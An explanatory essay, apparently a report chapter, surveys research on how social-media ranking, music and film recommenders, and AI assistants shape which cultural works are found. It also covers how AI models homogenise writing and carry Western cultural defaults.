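Community Notes has too few raters in small languages. X publishes 7.76% of Greek notes, compared with 10.85% of notes worldwide, but the Greek figure rises to 11.68% when Andreou and Sirivianos hold the number of ratings per note constant. They also cite simulations in which small coordinated groups could manipulate which notes appeared. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) reports that raters who mark a note as helpful may receive negative feedback if the system later classes it as unhelpful, which gives them a reason to rate notes the way they expect the system to.

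The formula measures agreement, not truth. If both camps believe the same false claim, a note correcting it will score badly.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Community Notes decides which notes to attach to posts. Whether bridging and similar ideas would improve a whole feed is a separate matter, and the largest test so far is the one that Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. From September 2024 to February 2025, around the US presidential election, a browser extension rearranged the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. It assigned each of them at random to the platforms' ordinary ranking or to one of five alternatives:

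- *Uprank Bridging* raised posts and comments that software classed as, for example, compassionate or curious.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same and also lowered insults and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced them with posts that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value.
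- *Add News* inserted stories from 95 credible outlets of varied politics.

The main outcome was affective polarisation, how much more warmly people feel about their own party than about the other. Across the five algorithms it fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 100 degrees, the gap in warmth shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler towards their own side. Time on X rose by 19 seconds a day, while time on Facebook fell by 22 seconds and on Reddit by 12. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (0.038 standard deviations), mostly because of *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*. The algorithms had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party or support for political violence.

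The organisers don't know why X differed. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford guesses that X's feed had become so infuriating that a calmer one was a relief.

Such a small effect could still matter because a platform could apply it to everybody, indefinitely. American affective polarisation has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so a 1.5-degree reduction undoes two and a half years of that rise. The effect could also be larger if a platform adopted one of these algorithms outright. The extension couldn't reach phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and under a platform-wide change people might share less hostile material with one another and authors might write less of it. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's announcement, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, calls the effects permanent and potentially compounding, but six months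 of data can't show that.

There are good reasons to expect less. The study had ten main outcomes, and the fall in polarisation was statistically significant only at the usual 5% level, while the worsening of people's experiences was significant at the stricter 1% level. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey. Neither of the two algorithms closest to pure bridging, *Uprank Bridging* and *Diverse Approval*, had a statistically significant effect on polarisation on its own, although the estimates for all five algorithms were in the same direction and the study couldn't reliably distinguish between them. Support for violence, one of the main reasons to worry about polarisation, did not fall along with polarised feelings.

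The hoped-for change in what authors write could also go wrong. The team had to drop a classifier for "nuance" because it mostly measured comment length. On a platform that used it, people would soon write longer comments.

A shorter experiment on X found a somewhat larger effect. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms. The experiment had 1,256 participants. After a three-day baseline, the researchers spent seven days moving such posts down in some feeds and adding more of them to others. People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Seeing fewer of the posts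 also reduced anger and sadness during scrolling, and seeing more increased them, but these differences did not appear in the survey afterwards. The researchers detected no change in time spent, likes or reposts.

Piccardi's 2.1 degrees covers only warmth towards the other party, while Stray and colleagues' 1.5 combines feelings about both parties. The difference between the studies is therefore larger than it looks, though Stray and colleagues treat the two figures as similar. Piccardi's treatment was also much stronger, cutting people's exposure to the hostile posts by 91%.

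### Who picks the values, and whether they make echo chambers

The Challenge's organisers chose two of the algorithms, and a panel of academics picked the other three from a competition. Participants agreed to the experiment but had no say over what their feeds would promote. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* acknowledges the danger that a platform or government could use value-based ranking to push its own values on a population.

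Engagement ranking isn't neutral either. The engagement feeds in that study emphasised pleasure and novelty, and values centred on the self appeared far more strongly than values centred on society. When people set their own sliders, they raised care for others much more than wealth or status. Letting people choose may therefore be the natural alternative to self-centred feeds, but some will choose feeds that many others consider harmful.

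Feeds matched to people's values could also become echo chambers, in which people mostly see views like their own. People who share a value can still hold different opinions, as when two people who prize caring disagree about immigration. But participants tended weakly to turn up related values together and turn down opposing ones, so a person who wants more tradition may also ask for less independent thought. The study did not follow participants for long enough to see whether their outlooks narrowed. Bridging avoids this problem but favours content that few people object to.

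### What platforms have adopted

By late 2026, the big platforms had added other signals to engagement ranking but had not replaced it. In 2021, Facebook stopped ranking political posts higher for predicted comments and shares. *Paper Skygest* (2026) notes that Instagram lets users select topics for their feeds. Facebook has its own Community Notes, which also look for agreement among contributors who normally disagree, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Facebook Community Notes*. This method, called bridging, determines which notes appear beneath a post but does not change the order of the feed.

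X still adds up weighted predictions of what each reader will do. In July 2026 it began to boost replies from people the reader follows, as Moon (2026) reports in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*. Mick found that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" had grown from 43.2 points in August to 55.72 by early December. By then it equalled 78.7 likes, up from 75 the week before. Bluesky remains the exception among sizeable networks, and several members of the Challenge team are building open-source software to bring their kind of ranking there.

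### Music, film and art

Nearly all of these experiments measured political outcomes. For entertainment, the evidence is mostly YouTube's test with "trashy" videos and what platforms say they do. Instagram, for example, surveys people on whether a short video was entertaining or funny and predicts the answers for others. *Alexandria* (2025) let people re-rank their feeds using a library of 78 values. Participants commonly turned up values such as "Cheerful", "Quality of Content" and "Imaginative", which hints at what they might want from culture.

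Bridging would be easy to try on films, because the Community Notes formula is a standard one from recommender systems. A film recommender uses the whole sum, so it recommends slasher films to people who love them. A bridging version would ignore the viewpoint part and rank films by their own term, so everybody would see more of the films that slasher fans and costume drama fans both enjoy. That might give people more films in common. It would also push down a slasher film that a small audience adores and everyone else hates, and plenty of art is made for a small audience. No published experiment seems to have tried this with music or film, so nobody knows how large either effect would be.

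## How ranking systems and AI assistants decide which works are found

People can rate only the films they have watched, and most people never come across most films. So it helps to distinguish quality, exposure and popularity. Quality here means how much people like a work once they have tried it. Exposure is how many people get the chance to try it, and popularity is how many take it up.

If a streaming app offers a ballad to 10,000 listeners and 2% save it, and offers a folk song to 500 listeners and 10% save it, the ballad gets 200 saves and the folk song gets 50. A chart based on saves would show the ballad as four times as popular, although listeners who were offered the folk song were five times as likely to save it. Similarly, if few people play the AI tracks that Deezer leaves out of its recommendations, that may be partly because few people were offered them.

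### The Music Lab

It is hard to tell how closely popularity follows quality, because nobody can rerun history to see whether a hit would succeed again. To study this, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, ran the same small market many times in parallel. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 people, most of whom came from a website for teenagers, could play, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

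Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The software placed each of the others at random in one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song began with zero downloads in every world.

The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among people who saw no download counts. Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds with counts, so the hits were bigger and the flops were worse. The worlds also disagreed about which songs were the hits. The best songs never failed outright and the worst never became big hits, but a song in between could end up nearly anywhere. The worlds had the same songs and the same kind of people, so the differences came from luck in who downloaded what early on, even though the winner in any one world would have looked like the obvious choice afterwards.

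In a second version, the site listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid, and both inequality and unpredictability rose. That version combined the influence of the download count with that of position on the page. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (Epstein, Groh and colleagues, 2021) reviews later experiments that separated the two. One found that position had twice the effect of the count.

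A reanalysis of the Music Lab data suggests why. The counts changed which songs people tried, but once they had listened to a song, the counts did not affect whether they downloaded it. This would also explain why an attempt to repeat the experiment in a computer lab found no social influence. It used only ten songs, so participants could listen to all of them.

In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's "popular" feed with the same ten posts in rotated order. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut its odds of being picked by about 40%, but people rated its quality, relevance and trustworthiness about the same. Few participants thought that position had affected their choices. Visible upvote and comment counts had no significant effect, perhaps because every post in the "popular" feed has plenty of both.

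In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts inverted the popularity of the songs in a music market with 12,207 participants, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real. The very best songs recovered in the long run, but people downloaded less music overall, which suggests that the deception also left listeners worse off.

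*On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) disputes the usual conclusion drawn from the Music Lab, that social influence makes a market unpredictable. It argues that this happens only when the site ranks songs by popularity. If the site ranks them by quality, the market reliably converges on the same hits, and visible download counts help people find good songs. This is a fair objection, but a site can measure quality only by first having people try the songs.

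### The loop between exposure and data

Recommender systems learn from how people respond to the items they are shown. Those responses determine what the systems show next, so if one of two equally good songs is shown more at first, it can collect more plays and then be recommended more often.

Suppose 10% of listeners would save each of two songs, A and B. On the first day, the app offers each song to 100 people, and by luck 12 save A and 8 save B. From the second day on, the app makes 200 recommendations a day, 160 for the song with more saves and 40 for the other. For simplicity, assume that exactly 10% of listeners save each song from then on.

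| After day | A: total listeners | A: total saves | B: total listeners | B: total saves | A's share of saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 12 | 100 | 8 | 60% |
| 2 | 260 | 28 | 140 | 12 | 70% |
| 3 | 420 | 44 | 180 | 16 | 73% |
| 10 | 1,540 | 156 | 460 | 44 | 78% |

After ten days, song A has three and a half times as many saves, and the whole gap results from four lucky saves on the first day.

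An app that ranked by the rate of saving would do better. By day ten the rates are 10.1% for A and 9.6% for B, so the app would rate the two equal songs almost equally. It could do this only because it kept offering B to 40 people a day. If it had given A all 200 slots, its estimate for B would have stayed at 8%, with no new listeners to correct it. Modern recommenders mostly predict rates, so their estimates are weakest for works they have stopped showing or have never shown.

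*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that a recommendation model from Deezer, run on a dataset of Spotify playlists, distributed its recommendations unevenly among artists. The Gini coefficient was 0.87, where 0 means that every artist gets the same number of recommendations and 1 means that one artist gets them all. The model also recommended common songs more often than their frequency in its training data would justify, and it never recommended many rare songs.

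Showing a work to more people doesn't always lead a ranking system to keep showing it. Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Loop*, tried to get more new releases onto the home page of YouTube Music, whose ranking model trains continuously on the past four weeks of behaviour. The simplest method was to multiply the scores of recent releases. Listeners saw more of them at first, but didn't click on them often enough. The model learned from the missing clicks, other parts of the system demoted items that people kept ignoring, and within days new releases appeared about as often as before.

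Estimating how unsure the model was about each item and boosting the uncertain ones worked better. Listening to day-old releases rose by 7.75% with no measurable loss of engagement, although the range of artists on the home page narrowed slightly. Another method estimated how much of each click was due to the item's position on the page and ignored that part when ranking. This gave the least-shown fifth of items 9.2% more appearances and raised listening to music that was new to the user by 4.7%. But it cut listening to releases less than a week old by 3.4%, apparently because new songs by famous artists had been benefiting from their position on the page. Even within this one system, obscure old songs and brand-new songs needed different methods. The tests lasted two weeks or less, which is too short to show whether anyone's taste broadened.

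A temporary push can also have lasting effects. Luo (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that ran a campaign of sleep reminders to reduce late-night viewing. Late-night use rose by 14.75%, and the increase persisted for weeks after the experiment. Luo's explanation is that the campaign showed its content to people the recommender would not normally have chosen, they liked it, and the recommender learned to show them more. The new releases on YouTube Music got a similar push, but the feedback loop undid it because listeners weren't interested.

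A recommender also has less data about niche songs when the people who play them leave the platform. *Stay or Stray* (2026) analysed about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform and reports that close to half of the people who mainly played niche music left, compared with a quarter of those who mainly played popular music. We can't tell from the logs whether poor recommendations drove the niche listeners away, since they may have better places to find the music they like.

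### One listener's diet and everybody's

Whether recommenders narrow people's tastes depends on whether we look at the variety each person hears or the variety across the group. Suppose four people each listen to a different song, and a recommender then gets all four to listen to the same two songs. Each person now hears twice as many songs, but the group hears two instead of four. The reverse can also happen. If all four had been playing the same mix of jazz, rap, folk and opera, and a recommender steered each person to a different one of those genres, each would hear less variety while the group still covered all four genres.

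In an experiment reported in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020), Spotify showed a shelf of ten podcast suggestions to 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast there. For two weeks in 2019, some saw podcasts that a model picked based on the music they played, while the others saw the most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country. Personalisation raised podcast listening by 28.9%. Among people who played at least one podcast, the spread of each person's listening over podcast categories was 11.51% lower with personalisation, while variety across listeners was 5.96% higher.

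Part of the drop in individual variety may come from many light listeners joining the count. Nearly all of the extra listening came from people who would otherwise have played no podcasts, and someone who plays only one podcast scores zero for variety. Holtz and colleagues warn against reading the drop as an effect on individuals. They also cite an experiment by Lee and Hosanagar with the opposite result, in which recommendations left individual variety the same or higher and reduced variety across the group.

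*Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) examined music listening by over 100 million subscribers. Songs that people found through searches and their own collections were more varied than songs from personalised playlists, curated playlists and automatic radio stations. People whose listening broadened over time had moved away from these programmed sources. This doesn't show that recommendations narrow taste, because a radio station built around one song is supposed to sound like that song, and people may turn to it when they want more of the same. Spotify has some reason to want variety, because people who listened broadly were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave.

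In the largest recent experiment, Netflix kept some subscribers on an old version of its recommender from February to April 2025 while the rest got every improvement. The test included about 8.6 million people. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) report in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* that the improvements moved plays away from the most popular 5% of titles, mainly towards the moderately popular ones, and that the bottom half barely changed. A standard index of concentration fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays. People also watched 1.2% more distinct titles, so in this case variety increased a little for individuals and for the whole audience.

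Aridor and colleagues offer a model to explain why better recommendations mainly help moderately popular titles. In the model, a recommender that is unsure what someone likes suggests a hit. Better software needs less data to recognise that a particular viewer would prefer a lesser-known thriller. The hits gain little because the old software already matched them well, and titles in the bottom half have too few viewers to learn from. The experiment, whose researchers all worked for Netflix, undermines the claim that better recommendations must draw viewers away from moderately popular titles. But it compared a good recommender with a slightly better one, so it can't show whether Netflix viewers would watch more varied things with no recommender at all.

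Because real experiments rarely run long enough to detect a gradual loss of variety, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated two years of shopping and music listening, starting from the records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm. The simulation varied how often people followed recommendations and retrained the recommenders every month. At any given time, people who followed recommendations more often tended to choose a wider variety of items, especially in music, but everyone's choices became less varied over the months. Some recommenders sharply concentrated the group's Amazon purchases on the most popular items, while changes in the group's music listening were mild.

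The individual narrowing is hard to attribute to recommenders, because it appeared at every rate of recommender use, including zero. The simulated shoppers drew many of their own choices from what they had already bought, which would narrow their purchases even without a recommender. The simulation is better evidence that the choice of recommender and the kind of goods both matter.

Coavoux and Aussant (2025), in *Streaming Platforms, Filter Bubbles, and Cultural Inequalities*, compared people in a 2018 French survey who used streaming platforms with otherwise similar people who didn't. Platform users consumed a greater variety of music, films and especially television. Curious people may be more likely to subscribe, and matching on survey answers can't fully rule out that explanation. Streaming also widened the gap in variety between social classes.

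The evidence gives little support to the fear that recommenders trap each listener in a shrinking bubble. It gives more support to the worry about works with hardly any audience, which even Netflix's improvements barely helped. Another concern is that merging small audiences into one global chart could reduce variety overall, even if each person's own choices stayed as varied as before. Epstein and colleagues repeated the Music Lab experiment with AI-generated pictures of hybrid animals and sixteen separate worlds. Visible votes again produced runaway winners, but they also produced local trends that differed between worlds and made the worlds more diverse as a group.

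### How makers adapt

Creators notice what a ranking promotes, and pop songs are a familiar example. *Drawing listener attention in popular music* (Léveillé Gauvin, 2018) found that the average introduction of a top-ten single in the United States shrank from over 20 seconds in 1986 to about 5 seconds in 2015. Spotify counts a play only after 30 seconds, which gives musicians a good reason to start the vocals early. But Spotify reached the United States only in 2011, so streaming explains at most part of the change. Radio and the skip button on CD players had already encouraged shorter introductions.

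On YouTube, a creator can upload several thumbnails for one video. The site shows them to different viewers and, before most of the audience arrives, keeps the one that leads to the most watch time.

Musicians can also trade royalties for exposure. Under Spotify's Discovery Mode, a label marks songs for extra weight in radio and autoplay, and Spotify keeps 30% of the recording royalties from plays there. The label needs about 43% more plays in those places to break even (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). That can pay off for the first label to sign up, but if every label joins, no song gains an advantage over the others and all of them earn less. Critics compare Discovery Mode to payola, the practice of paying radio stations to play records.

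Memes adapt more directly. Video editors such as ByteDance's CapCut offer templates with the cuts, effects and music already in place, and the user adds a few clips. This lets people with no editing skills join a joke on the day it spreads. The template also determines which parts of the joke can vary.

Ranking also influences what people learn to post. Chan and colleagues cite research in which users who suddenly became popular posted more often and made their new posts resemble the one that had taken off. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalysed the Twitter feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected in February 2023, using 376 people balanced between left and right. Elon Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of them and in the ranked feeds of 179. Accounts that posted more agitating material gained visibility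 from the ranking, as did accounts that Musk replied to or retweeted. These are correlations, but an ambitious user looking at the ranked feed would have concluded that agitating posts and Musk's attention bring visibility.

### When the reader is an AI system

AI assistants and search systems increasingly read web pages before people do, then summarise or cite them. Typically, search software fetches passages that seem relevant to a question, and a language model then writes an answer from a handful of them and links to some. A page can be left out at either step, and if the model answers from its training alone, it may cite no sources.

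Readers seldom follow the links in Google's AI summaries. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to a results page with an AI summary, and in 15% of visits without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits, so a publisher can supply the answer and get almost no visitors from it. Google tends to show summaries for questions with short answers, which would get fewer clicks anyway, so the summaries probably didn't cause the whole gap between 8% and 15%. The data are also old for a product that changes this fast.

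When AI assistants answer questions from web pages, publishers have a reason to write for the model. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023) named this practice "generative engine optimisation" in *GEO*. They had a language model answer questions from the top five Google results, rewrote sources in nine ways, and measured how much of the answer drew on each source, giving more weight to early sentences. Adding quotations raised a page's share by about 40%, and adding statistics or references to sources raised it by about 30%. Stuffing the page with keywords, an old search-engine tactic, slightly reduced it. Citing sources more than doubled the share of the page in fifth place and cut that of the top page by about 30%. An obscure site could therefore gain a lot, but other sites would lose space because an answer has limited room. The experiment used a 2023 model, and newer ones may respond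 differently. It also did not measure accuracy, and a made-up statistic might work as well as a real one.

Whether a person or a model wrote a text may also affect whether AI systems select it. In *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), language models chose between human-written and machine-written versions of product descriptions, scientific abstracts and film summaries. The models picked the machine-written text more often than human judges did, most clearly for products. The study had few human judges and its models are now outdated, and choosing between two descriptions is simpler than choosing sources for an answer. If the preference carries over to search, though, authors who let a model rewrite their work would get more exposure than those who don't, without readers ever comparing the two versions. This would also make AI output even more uniform.

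### An essay that nobody reads

Suppose a woman writes a long essay on the lentil soups of her region that includes her grandmother's opinions, a quarrel between two villages and a theory about lemons. She puts a statistic in every paragraph so that AI assistants will cite it. They do, and 40,000 people learn to add the lemon after taking the pot off the heat, but nobody ever opens the page. It is unclear whether the essay is still part of human culture.

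The advice about the lemon is clearly culture. It began with a person, spread to other people and changed how they cook, so it meets even the strict definition that Brinkmann and colleagues start from. It matters little that a machine passed it on, just as it matters little that most people know Darwin's ideas from schoolbooks.

The model that picked the lemon tip out of the essay had no reason to keep the quarrel or the grandmother. People who learn about Darwin from schoolbooks can rely on somebody having read him, argued with him and decided what to pass on, but nobody has done that for the essay. Its jokes can't catch on, and no other writer can borrow its tone. So the essay counts as culture only to the extent that pieces of it reach someone. The next writer may reasonably conclude that the grandmother was a waste of effort and publish the tip on its own.

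## Variety, sameness and the cultural defaults of AI models

Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of works or ideas across a population, and it can happen even while every work improves. If the next writer leaves the grandmother out, for example, readers get a shorter page, but the web has one fewer essay unlike the others.

Suppose ten cooks enter a village soup competition. On their own they make ten different soups, which the judges score at 5.5 out of 10 on average. The next year all ten ask an AI assistant for advice. Every cook scores higher and the average rises to 7, but eight of them make a smoked paprika soup. The chance that two soups picked at random are the same kind rises from zero to 62%. This is better for someone who eats one bowl and worse for someone who wants to taste ten soups or find an idea for next year. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) roughly defines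 the diversity of a community as the average rarity of its members, which fell in the second year because most of the soups were the same kind.

### Better stories that resemble one another

The best-known early evidence comes from short fiction. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third had no access to AI, a third could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people, who didn't know which writers had had help, rated the stories from the AI groups higher on average.

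Doshi and Hauser measured similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from texts so that texts about similar things get similar lists. Comparing two lists gives a score close to 1 for near-paraphrases and close to 0 for unrelated texts. With scores multiplied by 100, access to one AI idea raised a story's similarity to the rest of its group by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The unaided stories' scores spanned about 8 points, so the increase was roughly a tenth of the normal range. The stories also moved about 5% closer to the AI's ideas, which suggests that writers stayed near the ideas they were given.

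That is a modest effect, and every writer in the experiment was drawing on the same model.

### Whether different models give different answers

People may not restore much variety by using different models instead of all consulting GPT-4. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave 22 models and 102 people standard creativity tests, such as thinking of unusual uses for a fork. The models' answers were much more alike than people's, even when the comparison included only one model from each developer. Instructions to be more creative made the models' answers slightly more varied, but still less varied than people's.

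In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked models for single words and counted exact matches instead of using embeddings. Parikh gave 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models, eight times each. *Oak* made up 95% of the trees and *hammer* 95% of the tools. When asked to pick any word, models chose *serendipity* 46% of the time. Parikh compared 20 of the categories with examples that American students had listed around 2004. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. Models that avoid the top answer also tend to give the same second one. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard. Someone who asks three assistants for a fresh idea may therefore get the same one from each.

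The students were a narrow group, and a broader one would probably have given more varied answers. In one category, countries, the students' answers were less varied than the models'. Two-thirds of the students named the United States, while the models named it twice in 820 answers and spread the rest over places such as Japan, France and Canada.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 real, open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by companies in different countries, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in an advertisement for phone cases.

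Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request have similar embeddings because they share a topic and a format. They collected pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, and 20 to 32% of those pairs also had similarity scores above 0.8. Jiang's pairs exceeded that score two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also show that Jiang's main example, metaphors about time, was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Even so, 80.5% of the metaphors about time in their own sample included a river. Neither team collected metaphors from people, who may use rivers nearly as often.

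Whether models are becoming more alike depends on the measure. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average distance between different companies' answers (1 minus their similarity) fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the unusual-uses test, but only from 0.34 to just above 0.32 on everyday open-ended requests. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 25 measures, including vocabulary, sentence structure, layout and stock openings. It found that newer models repeat themselves more but differ more from one another on 14 of the 21 measures that changed.

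The two results are compatible because Qiu and colleagues also found that overall meaning, which is mostly what Patel's embeddings capture, converged while differences in wording and form grew. Those differences matter more for some kinds of culture than for others. Different wording is enough to make two poems on the same subject distinct, but business plans with the same idea compete for the same customers however they are worded.

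### Where defaults come from

A model's cultural defaults are the values, style and references it uses when the user specifies none. Defaults start with the training text, but models don't just repeat its most common words. *Serendipity* ranked 113th in ordinary frequency among the 122 words that Parikh's models picked. The top answer in a category took 63% of responses on average, compared with the 12% expected if the models had answered in proportion to word frequency.

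Developers first train a base model to continue text, then fine-tune it on example conversations, and then adjust it towards answers that raters or programs score highly. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tried to find out which step creates the sameness. They fine-tuned a base model on about a thousand examples, 30 of which taught it the format of a metaphor. None of the 30 covered the five topics they later tested, yet the model favoured a particular image for each of four topics.

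Fortier and colleagues then added one new metaphor per topic. For time it was a sandwich, "made in the morning and eaten at noon". The model did not adopt any food metaphor, and 48% of its time metaphors were still rivers. It began to use the sandwich only after five to seven copies were added. When the added example used an image the model already favoured, that image's share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. They conclude that the sameness is already present in the base model, and that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies it. Parikh's tests on open models support this. In the largest model, the share of answers matching the consensus rose from 23% to 54% with fine-tuning on examples, and later steps changed it little.

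Preference tuning can still narrow the range of a model's outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites research in which raters favoured typical answers over equally correct but less typical ones, though it adds that some models are more varied than the data they imitate. Particular habits can also be traced to training data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's recurring stories about a lighthouse and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data.

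The final step is decoding, in which software chooses the next fragment of text from the model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives oak 60%, birch 30% and rowan 10%. A setting called temperature controls how closely the software follows these odds. At temperature 1 it draws trees in those proportions. At 0.5 it squares the probabilities and rescales them, so oak gets 78%, birch 20% and rowan 2%. At 0 it always picks oak. Another common setting, top-p, discards the least likely options, and with top-p at 0.9 rowan would never appear. A model trained on many texts about rowans could therefore answer millions of people without mentioning one.

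### Whose values a model falls back on

Researchers can test a model's values by giving it the questions that pollsters ask around the world, for example about religion, trust in strangers or respect for authority. Tao and co-authors did this with five OpenAI models in *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (2024). All five gave answers closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the later models were told to answer as a person from a given country, their answers moved closer to the real survey results for 71 to 81% of countries. The instruction didn't help for the rest. Few users are likely to give such an instruction, since few people change any setting.

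A model's country of origin seems to matter less than one might expect. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that even Chinese models may align more closely with American values. In the paper's own experiment, an American and a Chinese set of models completed eight tasks from cross-cultural psychology in English and in Chinese, with 100 runs per condition. In studies of people, East Asians tend to pay more attention to background and context than North Americans do. The models' country of origin did not reliably predict such differences, and the models paid more attention to context when prompted in English than in Chinese. On questions about emotion, they often answered in the same relentlessly cheerful assistant persona.

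The experiment covered one set of models from each country, and other AI models scored many of the answers. It provides better evidence that a Chinese prompt doesn't produce a Chinese outlook than it does about Chinese AI in general.

### Indian and American writers with the same autocomplete

A default can also affect what people write themselves. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Each wrote four short texts in English, three about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and one asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Some people in each group, chosen at random, got suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed, which they could accept by pressing a key.

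Before the experiment, the researchers tested telling the model to give American suggestions. The suggestions stayed much the same, because they were already American. The model first suggested pizza or sushi as a favourite food and Christmas as a favourite festival. It switched to Indian suggestions only after the writer had typed something Indian.

Both groups wrote faster with AI. The Indians' average time per text fell from 278 seconds to 180, and the Americans' from 232 to 161. These reductions did not differ significantly in statistical terms. The paper's claim that Americans gained more is based on the gain per suggestion. AI supplied about 53% of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans', so the Indians had to rely on it more to save a similar amount of time.

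The suggestions also made the two groups' essays more alike, with average similarity rising from 0.48 to 0.54. To find out which group's style had changed, the researchers compared each group's AI-assisted essays with the other group's unaided ones. The Indians moved towards the Americans' natural style by 0.22 standard deviations, while the Americans moved towards the Indians' by 0.12. A program trained to guess the writer's country from the leave request was right 83% of the time when the request was written without AI and 60% when it was written with AI. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time. Grammar corrections don't explain the shift, since AI reduced the Indians' errors no more than the Americans'.

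In an essay written without AI, one Indian participant described Diwali, the festival of lights, as an occasion for worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, writing with AI, described family gatherings, joyous celebrations and a time "filled with happiness and warmth", which could equally describe Christmas. Three Indian participants chose sushi as a favourite food when writing with AI, and none did without it.

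Three essays are too few to show that anyone's tastes had changed, and both shifts in style were small by the usual standards. The Indian participants, who worked on an international platform, may also have been more familiar with American culture than most Indians. But the shifts were in the direction a Western default would produce.

Heavier use of AI has larger effects on writing. In a randomised trial reported in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays by people who relied heavily on AI clustered together, apart from the more varied essays of people who wrote without it. Heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice but were no less satisfied with them, so this sameness could spread without much complaint. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that traces of an author's native language fade when a model rewrites research abstracts. The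 paper treats this result as an upper limit on what happens in practice, because a single model rewrote every abstract.

### AI's favourite words in people's mouths

Words typical of chatbots have become more common in unscripted speech since the release of ChatGPT, according to a study by Yakura and co-authors summarised in *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026). That increase alone could reflect a fashion that the models had picked up from people, but the study also found that brief exposure to a chatbot's word choices led people to adopt them.

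People may also pick up these words from text that a model helped to write. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite estimates that by late 2024 AI had assisted with up to 24% of the text of corporate press releases and about 14% of the text of United Nations ones. A new word doesn't in itself reduce variety, but variety falls if speakers in Lagos, Glasgow and Delhi all replace different local words with the same one. The summary doesn't establish whether this is happening.

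### Small languages and Indigenous traditions

Models are most likely to fall back on cultural defaults where they have the least training text. Suppose a model was trained on millions of English recipes and only thirty from one mountain valley. If someone asks for the valley's traditional soup, the model will fill the gaps with common soup ingredients. A person who lives there will notice the mistake, but a grandchild who grew up abroad and wants to know what the family used to eat probably won't.

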